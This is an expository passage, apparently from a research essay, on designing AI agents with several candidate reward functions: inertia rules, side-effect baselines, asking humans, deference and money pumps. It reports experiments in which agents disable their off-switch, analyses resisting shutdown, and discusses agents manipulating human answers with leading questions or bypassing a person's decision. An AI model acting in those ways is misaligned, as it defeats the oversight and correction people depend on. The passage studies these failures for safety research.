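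Suppose a candidate reward function assigns -0.5 to each of ten steps of work and nothing after shutdown. Working is then worth -5, so shutting down is better. If we add 1 to the reward for every step of work, working is worth 5 and shutting down is worse. A designer can avoid this reversal by also assigning rewards to the time after shutdown, but then has to choose those rewards.

A further problem arises if every candidate reward function assigns positive reward while the agent is running and zero afterwards. Suppose the default is to send no command, and people are about to switch the agent off. Disabling the off-switch may then score higher than the default under every candidate.

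Turner and colleagues tested a related problem in a small grid world in which people switched the agent off unless it disabled the switch within two steps. They trained agents to preserve the ability to earn other rewards. Agents penalised only for reducing this ability disabled the switch, because staying on did not reduce it. Agents trained with the full method, which also penalised increases, left the switch alone. Inertia is closer to the version that failed, because it never rejects a change for raising value under a candidate reward function.

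Turner and colleagues want an agent to accept shutdown without having an incentive to shut itself down. An agent whose default is shutdown would switch itself off whenever its candidate reward functions disagreed, which could happen every time a smile and a click conflicted. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this by making waiting for a human a separate action. It sets the deference utility to 1 for waiting and -1 for acting immediately or switching off.

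### Doing what a human would have done

A designer could instead make the default whatever a competent human would do in the agent's place. If the human would have an ordinary, helpful conversation, the default is C and the agent keeps it. If the human would do D, the agent switches to C. It avoids A and B in both cases.

This requires the agent to predict what the human would do. Its predictions are likely to be worst in unfamiliar situations, where its candidate reward functions are also most likely to conflict. Some tasks have no human equivalent, such as adjusting thousands of servers every second. Others start with a step that is sensible only if a human can finish the job, such as a surgeon's first incision, which is a poor default for a robot that cannot complete the operation.

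A related standard is that an agent should do only what the user has authorised, and current AI agents often fail to meet it. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The standard does not specify which authorised action to take, so it cannot serve as a default by itself, but a designer could require the default to meet it.

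### Baselines in research on side effects

Researchers faced a similar choice when they tried to stop agents from causing side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. A common method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for its task:

total reward = r − β·d(s, s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the actual state of the world and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far the two states differ, and β sets the weight on that difference. The agent only compares the world with the baseline, so it need not be able to bring the baseline about, whereas an inert agent must be able to carry out its default.

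The main baselines are:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

Krakovna and colleagues compared these baselines in small grid worlds, scoring ideal behaviour as 1 and the undesirable behaviour as 0. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is an irreversible change from the starting state, so an agent that compares the world with that state has an incentive to take the sushi off the belt. Two methods that measured lost opportunities scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with the other two.

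In another world, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline kept penalising the agent for the intact vase. Many versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. This did not happen with the stepwise baseline, which penalises each action only once. In a third world, where the agent could push a box into a corner, success depended on how the researchers measured deviation rather than on the baseline.

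Turner and colleagues, who introduced the stepwise baseline, obtained similar results. Their agent passed all five tests with that baseline. With the inaction baseline, the agent put the rescued vase back. With the starting-state baseline, it disabled its off-switch and blocked a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later recommended using a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start instead. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The stepwise method can predict this and penalise the agent for opening the door, but the penalty applies whether or not the agent then closes it. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing would also lead to a broken vase, so leaving the door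 open adds no further penalty. If the agent compares the world with one in which it never left, it has a reason to close the door.

An inert agent can make the same mistake. Suppose candidate 1 rewards fast shopping and candidate 2 mostly rewards looking after the house, with these invented values:

| Plan | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the shop and leave the door open | 10 | -4 |
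| Go to the shop and close the door | 9 | 1 |
| Stand outside with the door open | 0 | -5 |

If staying at home is the default, going and closing the door is the only option that is better under both candidates. Once the agent has opened the door and stepped outside, doing nothing means standing there while the vase breaks. If this becomes the new default, going to the shop is better under both candidates whether or not the agent closes the door, so it may leave the door open. Bewley's reading avoids this because the plan to close the door is now the default, and abandoning that plan is worse under candidate 2.

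Using inaction from the start as the baseline brings back the agent's incentive to return the vase to the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest removing this incentive by rewarding every state in which the task is complete, such as those with an intact vase. Lindner and colleagues object that these rewards could encourage the agent to ignore other side effects of those states, that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that an agent still collecting rewards has a reason to resist shutdown. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline that allows closing the door but discourages putting the vase back.

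Krakovna and colleagues say that their baseline represents what happens by default, rather than a safe course of action. They use it to separate the effects an agent causes from those that would have happened anyway. If a vase would have broken without the agent, the agent does not count as having caused the breakage. This is reasonable for measuring side effects, but an inert agent carries out its default, so its designer also has to ask whether the default is good enough.

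### Why leaving things alone often works

Doing nothing is still often a reasonable default. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explains that people have usually been arranging a place to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the state of the place already reflects what they want. The robot is more likely to spoil this arrangement by acting than by doing nothing.

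"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" also describes how to infer people's preferences from the present state. If a fragile vase is still intact after Alice has been walking around it, she probably took care not to break it. The paper's algorithm considers what Alice might have done under different reward functions and favours those that make the present state likely. An agent with several candidate rewards could use the same evidence to rule some of them out.

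The evidence can also favour action. In one test, a toy train would stop unless someone gave it a new battery, but the robot's specified reward was only for reaching a door. Robots that avoided changing their surroundings let the train stop. Shah and colleagues' algorithm inferred from a missing battery and a running train that the human in the test wanted to keep the train going, and the robot supplied a battery.

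The algorithm learned nothing about a vase that was so far from Alice's route that she would never have broken it, and the robot walked through it. The algorithm also did worse when it assumed that Alice had been acting for much longer than she had. If she had been there for 100 steps, she must have waited until step 98 to put the battery in, which hardly any reward function would explain.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, extend this argument beyond the present state. They define baseline value as the expected value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and call any performance below it detrimental. The future without the agent tends to suit people because they have improved the world and will continue to do so, and because humans evolved to need what their surroundings provide, such as oxygen.

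These are good reasons to leave an arrangement alone if it works without the agent. They do not apply when the agent is driving a car, because the car's safety depends on the agent continuing to act.

### When doing nothing is the worst option

A commenter on *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs* wondered whether doing nothing, Byrnes's fallback for a cautious AI, might sometimes be clearly worse than the alternatives. The commenter suggested that the AI could keep its options open while it gathered information and communicated with others, but conceded that this might do much more harm than doing nothing. Byrnes replied that he was mainly thinking of an AI that people did not yet trust. He agreed that freezing forever would be a bad strategy for humans and eventually for AI too.

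Inertia avoids part of this objection because it compares options with the default instead of requiring them to be good. Suppose a kitchen is on fire, doing nothing is worth (-50, -50), and using an extinguisher is worth (-10, -10). Using the extinguisher is better than doing nothing under both candidate reward functions, even though all the values are negative.

The objection is harder to answer when the candidates rank the actions differently. If candidate 2 rewards only a clean floor, doing nothing might be worth (-50, 0) and using the extinguisher (-5, -1). An inert agent would then let the kitchen burn. A designer who foresees fires can write a default policy that uses the extinguisher on them. But this does not help in unforeseen emergencies, where the agent falls back on whatever the policy prescribes.

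### Changing the default to win approval

In the door example, the agent made its default worse by accident, but an agent might also do so deliberately. Suppose its default is doing nothing, worth (0, 0), so A is unacceptable under candidate 2. If the agent first sets up the automatic reminders, its default becomes (4, -3), and A becomes acceptable under both candidates.

Inertia can prevent this if the agent values the reminders correctly. If the agent assumes it will do nothing further after setting them up, they are worth (4, -3). If it expects to do A afterwards, the whole plan is worth about (10, -2). Inertia rules out both options because each is worse than the default under candidate 2.

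More generally, dominance is transitive, so if a new default dominates the old one and x dominates the new one, x also dominates the old one. A series of approved changes therefore cannot lead to an option that some candidate ranks below the original default. This guarantee requires the candidates to stay the same and the agent to value each change by the new default it produces. If the agent instead values a step as part of a longer plan, the guarantee holds only if it carries out that plan. The agent in the door example opened the door on the assumption that it would close it, but then reconsidered.

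Delayed effects can also defeat this protection. In an example by Turner and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for every step it stays on and has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. With their experiments' discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. But a method that compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step gives a difference of only 1, because it assumes that the agent will disable the switch on the next step instead. To measure the full effect, the method must compare the outcomes after several steps of inaction.

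An agent that talks to people can manipulate a default based on human choices in a different way, by changing what they would choose. If it persuades someone that nagging is harmless, that person may then choose A. A designer could base the default on what the person would have chosen without the agent's influence, but the agent would then have to estimate that choice.

Marklund and colleagues' baseline is harder to manipulate, because nothing the agent does can change what would have happened without it. But it cannot serve as a default action, because a deployed agent cannot choose never to have been deployed. Lindner and colleagues note that an agent's presence can affect its surroundings even if it does nothing.

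A designer could combine a fixed baseline with a default, so that the agent would leave its default only for an option that dominates both. In the door example, staying at home would be the fixed baseline, and candidate 2 would rule out leaving the door open even after the agent had stepped outside. If no option passed, the agent would still need a safe default that it could carry out from its current state. The fixed baseline would also become less relevant as the world changed.

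## Asking a human when the candidates disagree

An agent whose candidate rewards disagree can act anyway, keep its default, or ask a person. If the person knows whether the developers meant to reward clicks or smiles, one answer could settle a disagreement that would otherwise come up in every conversation. The agent still needs a default while it waits for the answer.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

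Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied learners that must never guess. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is correct. In each round it receives an input, possibly chosen by an adversary, and either predicts the output or returns "I don't know", in which case it observes the correct output. One inaccurate prediction makes the whole run a failure, and the learner may return "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

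With finitely many hypotheses and no errors in the answers, a simple procedure works:

1. Keep every hypothesis that fits the answers so far.
2. If all of them give the same output for the new input, return that output.
3. Otherwise return "I don't know", observe the correct output and delete every hypothesis that predicted something else.

When the learner returns "I don't know", at least two of the remaining hypotheses predict different outputs, so the correct output contradicts at least one of them. Each question therefore removes at least one hypothesis and never the correct one. If there are n hypotheses, only one can be left after n − 1 questions, so the learner asks at most n − 1 questions.

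An agent with several candidate rewards can ask a human which of two options the correct reward ranks higher. In the earlier example, where A (nagging) is worth (10, -2) and B (entertaining) is worth (-2, 10), one answer about A and B tells the agent which candidate is correct. With a hundred candidates, the agent needs at most 99 answers if each rules out at least one candidate, or about seven if each rules out half of those left.

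Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 observations.

Some sets of hypotheses require many more questions. Suppose a situation is acceptable only if certain of n yes-or-no conditions hold, and the learner doesn't know which ones matter. A learner that must never be wrong may need to ask on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, which is roughly a million when n is 40. If it is allowed to guess, it can assume "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure and will make at most n + 1 mistakes.

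If every mixture of two rewards is a candidate, there may be no limit to the number of questions the agent needs to ask. A comparison between two options shows only whether the correct weight lies above or below some threshold, and a later choice can always depend on a threshold inside the remaining range. Exact numerical answers avoid this. Li and colleagues show that d such answers are enough if the reward is a weighted sum of d features, because the agent can calculate every other value from them.

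The limit of n − 1 depends on the correct reward being among the candidates and on every answer being correct. If the correct reward was never in the set, the remaining candidates can all agree on the wrong option, and the agent will then act without asking.

### What agreement rules cost

*Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016) applies the same principle to a program that translates questions about US geography into database queries. The program translates a question only if every mapping from words to symbols that fits its training examples gives the same query. For example, from the translations of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can derive the translation of "area of Ohio" by adding and subtracting the examples, without determining which word produces which symbol.

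After training on 600 questions, the program fully translated only 59% of 280 new ones, but it made no mistakes. The best system at the time translated 91.1% correctly, without any guarantee about the rest. Khani and colleagues suggest passing the untranslated questions to a person, who would have to handle about two in five.

They also found that the program needs half as many human labels to reach the same performance if it requests a label only when it cannot derive the answer from earlier examples.

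Infinitely many mappings can fit the examples, but Khani and colleagues need to compare only two random ones. If any of these mappings disagree about a question, two random ones will almost certainly give different answers. An agent can't test for dominance this way, because two random candidates may both prefer x to y while a third prefers y.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, apply a form of unanimity to an agent that imitates a person instead of pursuing a reward. The agent keeps the most plausible models of how the person behaves, and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose. Suppose one model gives the person an 80% chance of nagging and a 20% chance of having an ordinary conversation, while another gives 10% and 90%. The agent then nags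 with probability 10%, has the conversation with probability 20% and asks with probability 70%.

Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency with three clients, who would leave if their restaurant recommendations didn't match their tastes. The agent started with about half a million models of the employee it was imitating. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three-eighths of the time steps, so the agent asked about roughly 4% of recommendations.

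Cohen and colleagues also prove that the probability of asking shrinks towards zero, although the total number of questions may be infinite. Their theorem bounds the expected sum of the cubes of these probabilities, but only very loosely. With the experiment's settings and equal initial weights on the models, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, whereas the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768. The simulation is therefore much more encouraging than the theorem, but it is a small example in which one of the models was exactly right, and they acknowledge that no computational model will match a real person perfectly.

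An agent can also ask because a situation is unfamiliar, even if its candidates agree. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent assumes that what it has learned in one situation carries over to similar ones, but less reliably the less similar they are. When nothing in its experience is similar enough, it asks a mentor, who shows it what to do.

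They prove that the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's performance and how often it asks for help both approach zero, even when some mistakes are irreversible. This would be impossible without help, because if one of two untried actions leads to permanently good results and the other to permanently bad ones, the agent can't tell which to try. The guarantee weakens as the number of dimensions n along which situations vary increases, because the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With ten dimensions, running the agent a million times longer only about halves the bound on its average shortfall.

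### What a question is worth

We can treat asking as another option with its own list of values. Suppose the agent asks a person whether to do A or B and then does as the person says. If the person knows which candidate is correct, they will answer A if it is candidate 1 and B if it is candidate 2, and either answer is worth 10 under the correct candidate. The plan is therefore worth (10, 10), minus whatever value is lost by asking.

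If asking lowers the reward by 1 under each candidate, the plan is worth (9, 9). It dominates doing nothing, the helpful conversation C at (3, 3) and the coin flip between A and B at (4, 4). An agent following Bewley's inertia rule, with doing nothing as its default, would therefore ask. Maximality and E-admissibility would permit asking but not require it, because A is still the best option under candidate 1, where it is worth 10. An agent following either rule could choose A and nag people without asking first.

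This calculation assumes that the person's answer depends on which reward is correct. If the person always says A, asking is worth no more than A, and inertia rules out asking.

Benavoli and colleagues analyse a similar choice as a game between a person and an AI assistant. The person has utilities that the assistant doesn't know, and reveals something about them by choosing between options. The assistant then proposes an action x in place of the status quo o. It has three possible moves:

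- carry out x immediately;
- do nothing, which leaves o in place;
- defer to the person, who either allows x or switches the assistant off, which also leaves o in place.

The assistant's payoff is the person's utility. Suppose first that the person has a single utility function, under which doing nothing (o) is worth 0 and x is equally likely to be worth 10 or -4. Carrying out x is then worth 3 on average. If the assistant defers, the person allows x only when it is worth 10, so deferring is worth 5 on average. When the person never errs and asking doesn't reduce the payoff, deferring is at least as good as carrying out x or doing nothing, because the average of the higher of two values is never less than the higher of their averages.

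The result changes if the person sometimes makes the wrong choice. With an error rate of e, deferring is worth 5 − 7e, which is more than 3 only if e is below 2/7, or about 29%. If the assistant is 90% confident that x is worth 10, carrying it out is worth 8.6, and deferring is better only if the person errs less than about 4% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to someone who makes mistakes is never the best choice for an assistant that is certain of the person's utility.

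They also ran 1,000 simulations of this single-utility case. In each, the assistant saw 30 noisy preferences generated from a random utility function and then chose one of the three moves. An assistant that relied only on its best estimate of the function never deferred. Three versions that represented their uncertainty in different ways made broadly similar decisions and sometimes deferred. The simulations support keeping track of uncertainty, but they did not involve incomplete preferences.

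### Why forced choices make a rational person look erratic

When developers collect comparisons between an AI system's responses, they usually don't let people say that two responses are incomparable. Benavoli and colleagues argue that this can make a rational person look unreliable. They imagine someone with two utilities who, when forced to choose between incomparable options, weighs the utilities against each other. The person means to give the first utility a weight t, but the actual weight varies a little from one choice to the next.

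Suppose this person has the two candidate rewards in the table as utilities and intends to weight them equally. A beats C when the weight on the first is above 5/12. If the weight varies between choices with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person chooses A about 80% of the time and C about 20%. The person always chooses C over D, because C dominates D. The apparent errors therefore occur only where the two utilities conflict.

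An assistant that treats these reversals as mistakes will conclude that the person is fallible. If it is also certain about the person's utility, it will stop deferring, even though the person has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people report that they cannot compare two options, and having the assistant learn several utilities instead of one.

The payoffs in the game are then lists of values, with one entry for each of the person's utilities, and the players compare them by dominance. Benavoli and colleagues assume that a person to whom the assistant defers allows x only if it is better than the status quo, which amounts to Bewley's inertia. Their Proposition 5 covers four cases:

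| | Assistant is certain | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Person makes no errors** | Neither other move dominates deferring | Neither other move dominates deferring |
| **Person makes errors** | Another move always dominates deferring | Depends on the case |

They note that these results hold specifically when one of the two options dominates the other. Otherwise, deferring can be worse than acting immediately. Suppose the status quo is worth (0, 0), and x is equally likely to be worth (10, -1) or (-1, 10). The person knows which, but either way x is worse than the status quo under one utility, so the person keeps the status quo. Deferring is therefore worth (0, 0), while carrying out x immediately is worth (4.5, 4.5) on average and dominates deferring.

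An assistant that compares averages would then bypass the person even though the person would certainly have refused. The coin flip between A and B raised the same problem, since the flip is an improvement under both candidates but each result is worse under one of them. A designer can avoid the problem here by requiring x to dominate deferring for every value that x might have. Neither (10, -1) nor (-1, 10) dominates (0, 0), so the assistant would no longer have grounds to bypass the person.

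### When the person gives a wrong answer

Li and colleagues' elimination procedure is fragile if the human's answers can be wrong. A wrong answer contradicts the correct candidate, so the agent permanently deletes that candidate. With only two candidates, one wrong answer leaves the agent certain of the wrong reward, and it never asks again because only one candidate remains.

If the human's errors are independent, the agent can reduce them by repeating each question and taking the majority answer. If the human is wrong 10% of the time, the majority of five answers is wrong just under 1% of the time. But an agent that settles 99 disagreements this way still has about a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong.

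The agent could also delete a candidate only after several answers have contradicted it. Similarly, when their training data may contain errors, Khani and colleagues keep every mapping that fits the data with no more than a set number of corrections. The more errors they allow for, the more mappings they keep and the fewer questions the program can answer.

For an agent with n candidates, we can calculate how many extra questions this takes. Suppose at most k answers are wrong, and the agent deletes a candidate once k + 1 answers have contradicted it. Every question adds at least one contradiction. The correct candidate can receive at most k contradictions, and each of the others at most k + 1 before the agent deletes it. The agent therefore asks at most

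(n − 1)(k + 1) + k

questions. With no errors, this is n − 1. With two candidates and one possible error, it is three, the same as taking the best of three answers. With 100 candidates and five possible errors, the limit rises from 99 to 599.

Neither method helps if the person makes the same mistake every time. An engineer who can't spot a subtle bug will approve the faulty code however often the agent asks. People can also know what they want but misjudge what an action will do. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees fail if the person and the assistant have different beliefs about the world. For questions about consequences, the agent might do better to show the person its predictions before asking, although this gives the agent more influence over the answer.

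### The cost of asking

In the single-utility example, deferring to a person who makes no errors was worth 5 and acting immediately was worth 3, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for asking is less than 2. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant certain of the person's utility will not defer, even to someone who never errs, if there is any penalty for asking. They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role should not penalise the assistant for sending messages.

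This advice removes one incentive to avoid supervision, but questions still take up people's time. An agent that ignores that time might ask about every disagreement between its candidates, even trivial ones. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that companies that charge per use earn more when people interact with their systems more often.

A designer could reduce the number of questions by letting the agent guess when mistakes do little harm. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies an agent that labels users' queries by either asking an expert or guessing from the expert's previous labels. If an agent has several candidate rewards, a mistake must do little harm under every candidate, since a small loss of clicks could be a large loss of smiles. Inertia is a safer way to reduce questions. If asking is too burdensome, the agent can have the helpful conversation,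 which is good under both candidates, and give up the larger gain it might have made by asking.

Armstrong suggests that the agent should seek information that distinguishes between rewards that fit the training data well but are hard to satisfy together. By this standard, it should ask about A and B but has no reason to ask about C and D, because both candidates prefer C to D.

### Questions that steer the answer

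An agent that chooses which questions to ask may also be able to choose the answers. Armstrong describes an AI that could ask either of two questions and predict that the answers would lead it to adopt very different rewards. Such an AI comes close to choosing its own reward and getting people to approve it. If the agent can predict an answer from the wording alone, the answer provides no evidence about which candidate reward is correct.

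Whether the agent has a reason to do this depends on how it values the result. Suppose B is worth only 6 under candidate 2, so that clicks are easier to earn than smiles. If the agent expects to be scored by whichever reward the answer selects, it will prefer a leading question that makes the person say "clicks", because it then scores 10 for certain instead of either 10 or 6.

The incentive disappears if the agent evaluates the question under each of its current candidates. An honest question is worth (10, 6), because the answer varies with the correct reward. A leading question that always gets the answer "clicks" is worth (10, -2), because it leads to A even if the developers meant to reward smiles. Inertia rejects the leading question for the same reason that it rejects A. This protection works only if the agent recognises that the question's wording determines the answer. It also fails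 if the agent deletes candidate 2 after an unintentionally leading question.

Armstrong proposes giving the AI examples of questions that people have labelled as manipulative or honest, and having it prefer questions that resemble the honest ones. The AI could also ask people to judge new examples. But these judgements are also answers to questions, so a sufficiently capable AI could influence them too. Armstrong expects that such an AI could eventually obtain any answer using only questions that count as honest by the standard it had learned. People would then have nothing more to teach it, and it would have to rely on its own judgement, perhaps with some added caution.

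### When the person cannot compare the options either

Asking works best when the person knows something the agent doesn't. Armstrong's developers may have meant only clicks, and if so they can tell the agent. But they may care about both clicks and smiles and have no settled view of how to trade one against the other. Each of the agent's candidates would then capture only part of what the developers want.

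A forced answer is harmful in this case. The person who chose A over C 80% of the time would usually lead the agent to delete the smile reward, and otherwise the click reward. Either way, the agent would permanently lose something the person cares about, even though the person answered sincerely.

If the person can answer "I can't compare them", the agent can keep both candidates. From that answer, it learns that the conflict lies in the person's values and that more questions of the same kind will not resolve it. It still has to choose between its default and an action that is acceptable under both candidates, if there is one.

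The person might still tell the agent to choose A, as people often do when they have to choose between things they cannot compare. The agent could follow this instruction once without treating it as evidence that smiles don't matter. It would then have to ask again the next time clicks and smiles conflicted, so Li and colleagues' limit on the number of questions would no longer apply.

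## Sequences of choices: exploitation, missed gains and the order of offers

A series of choices can leave an agent worse off under every candidate reward even if each choice is acceptable on its own. Critics of incomplete preferences often make this point with a money pump, which *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) defines as a case where someone pays a fee only to return to a decision they have already faced.

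Suppose the agent holds A+, worth (10.1, -1.9), which is 0.1 better than A under each candidate. A trader makes two offers:

1. The agent can keep A+ or swap it for B, worth (-2, 10).
2. If it now has B, it can keep B or swap it for A, worth (10, -2).

B is incomparable with both A+ and A. If the agent considers each offer separately, maximality and E-admissibility permit the first swap because B is better under candidate 2, and the second because A is better under candidate 1. An agent that makes both swaps ends up with A, a worse version of what it started with. The trader can then offer to turn A back into A+ for a fee worth 0.05 under each candidate. This trade is an improvement under every candidate, so the agent pays and the cycle can start again.

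The agent may make the first two swaps but does not have to, so a result by Schervish and colleagues does not cover them. They call a bet favourable if a rule requires the person to take it rather than not bet, and prove that under maximality or E-admissibility no finite collection of favourable bets can add up to a sure loss. The same holds for rewards, because steps that each gain under every candidate must also gain in total. But the swap from A+ to B changes the two values by (-12.1, 11.9), and the swap from B to A changes them by (12, -12). Neither swap is favourable, because each loses under one candidate, so the result does not stop the agent from making both and losing 0.1 under each candidate.

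### Inertia and the order of offers

If the default is whatever the agent currently holds, inertia blocks the money pump at the first offer, because the agent keeps A+ unless B dominates it, and B does not. More generally, every swap an inert agent accepts raises the value of what it holds under every candidate reward function, so it can never return to an earlier position.

Such an agent also never finishes with an option that is worse under every candidate than one it turned down. Suppose it refused x while holding h and finished with z. Then z either is h or dominates h. If x dominated z, x would also dominate h, so the agent would have accepted x.

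However, the result can depend on the order of the offers. Suppose the agent starts with (0, 0) and someone offers it (5, 1) and then (1, 5), each as a replacement for what it has. It accepts (5, 1), which is better under both candidates, and then refuses (1, 5), which is worse under candidate 1. If the offers come in the opposite order, it ends up with (1, 5). Both results improve on the starting point, but whoever controls the order decides under which candidate the gain is larger.

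An early gain can also block a much larger one. After accepting (5, 1), the agent would refuse (4.9, 100). It can also reject several offers when a lottery over them would dominate what it holds. If it first accepts (1, 1), it will refuse both (10, 0.5) and (0.5, 10), although a fair coin toss between those two has an expected value of (5.25, 5.25).

### Single steps and whole plans

The problem is worse when the steps add up instead of replacing one another. Suppose one step is worth (5, -1) and the next is worth (-1, 5). An agent that judges each step separately refuses both, just as it refuses A on Monday and B on Tuesday, although together the steps are worth (4, 4). The agent can avoid this loss by judging the two steps as one plan and then carrying it out.

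| How the agent decides | What it does | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each step against doing nothing more | Refuses both | (0, 0) |
| Chooses the plan of taking both, then reconsiders with stopping as the default | Takes the first and refuses the second | (5, -1) |
| Predicts that it would reconsider in this way | Refuses both | (0, 0) |
| Chooses the plan of taking both and keeps to it | Takes both | (4, 4) |

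Decision theorists call an agent naive if it chooses the plan it likes best at each point without considering whether it will follow through. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, and a resolute agent carries out its original plan even if it would now prefer something else. Here the naive agent does worst by the standard of unanimous approval, because candidate 2 ranks the result below doing nothing.

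As in the door example, inertia can make the agent resolute if the default is to continue the current plan, because stopping after the first step would be worse under candidate 2. Bewley's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which an agent that judges each step separately misses no such gain, but these conditions fail when the same doubt about the reward recurs.

*Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* questions whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible for people. It models a person as a series of selves who cooperate by ruling out some decisions in advance or by following, perhaps only up to a point, what earlier selves recommended. A designer could store a plan in an artificial agent more easily, but resolute choice is also harder to compute. A resolute agent's choice can depend on options it has already passed up, so dynamic programming, which solves the last decisions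 first and works backwards, is at best an auxiliary tool.

Judging whole plans also makes the agent rely on its forecasts. Suppose the second step becomes available only with probability p. The plan of taking the first step, and the second if possible, is worth (5 − p, 5p − 1). This dominates doing nothing when p is above 1/5. At p = 1/2, the plan is worth (4.5, 1.5), but half the time the agent is left with (5, −1). An agent that overestimates p could take many first steps that are bad under candidate 2 and never get the second steps that would make up for them.

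### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule for sequences of choices that needs no default. The rule refines strong maximality, which comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under strong maximality, the agent rejects every option that it likes less than another, and then any option that it considers exactly as good as a rejected one. Bradley shows that this always leaves something to choose if and only if the agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, a condition that dominance meets.

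Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies the test to whole plans and requires the agent to pick, among the plans that are acceptable now, one that was not strictly dominated earlier. In the money pump, an agent that has swapped A+ for B finds both B and A acceptable. But A+ dominated A when both were available, and nothing dominated B, so the agent keeps B. It can finish with A+ or B but never with A. The agent applies the extra condition only to plans that are already acceptable, so the condition never requires it to act against its current preferences.

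Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss and it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His main theorems cover several kinds of agent:

- A naive agent that knows all its future options and follows DSM can reach exactly those outcomes that were strongly maximal at the start. A similar result holds when chance events intervene, provided their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
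- A sophisticated agent that follows ordinary strong maximality can still miss a sure gain. With DSM it does not, even if the probabilities depend on its plans, as they would if someone predicted its choice and acted on the prediction.
- A resolute agent is invulnerable by construction, because it carries out a plan that was undominated when it chose it.

These results show that incomplete preferences need not lead to exploitation, but not that the agent will be cautious. For the two steps worth (5, -1) and (-1, 5), DSM rules out refusing both, because taking both is better under each candidate. It still permits taking only one, which is worse than refusing both under one of the candidates. A designer who wants to prevent this could also require the whole plan to dominate the default. In this example, the agent would then have to take both steps.

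### Would the agent complete its own preferences?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to get rid of them. Their example is a pair of friends, John and David, who share a pizza and rate the toppings as follows.

| Topping | John's rating | David's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
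| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

The friends receive a few random offers to swap their current pizza for another. Either can veto a swap, so together they behave like an inert agent with two candidate rewards. John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that the friends sign a contract before the offers arrive. Under the contract, John gives up his veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. They choose the two probabilities so that the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. They then get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which is better for both.

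According to Wentworth and Lorell, such a contract is available whenever an agent prefers one state to another but cannot compare a third with either. An agent with no such incomparable state already behaves as if it maximised a single utility function. They conclude that agents will keep signing contracts or modifying themselves until their preferences are effectively complete.

We can work out what such a contract would mean for steps worth (5, -1) and (-1, 5). Suppose a fraction f of the steps on offer are of the first kind. Accepting everything gives an average per offer of

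(6f − 1, 5 − 6f),

and both entries are positive when f lies between 1/6 and 5/6. If f is 0.9, accepting everything gives (4.4, -0.4), so candidate 2 would object. But the agent could accept every step of the rarer kind and only a third of the commoner kind, which gives (1.4, 0.2). Randomising restores the balance, as it does in the pizza example.

This policy has an expected gain under both candidates, but the agent can no longer refuse a step because it is a loss under one of them. The agent also has to estimate f. If it commits to accepting everything because it expects equal numbers of each kind of step, and ten steps worth (5, -1) arrive instead, it ends up with (50, -10).

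Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. The friends ignore the future when they trade but plan ahead when they sign the contract. They must also share the same beliefs about future offers, and the value of holding a particular pizza may change as opportunities to trade run out. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the mix of foresight and short-sightedness could still be realistic if a designer or training process adjusts an agent's preferences beforehand and the agent then trades without considering the future. Developers who reward total performance might therefore unintentionally remove the incompleteness from an agent's preferences.

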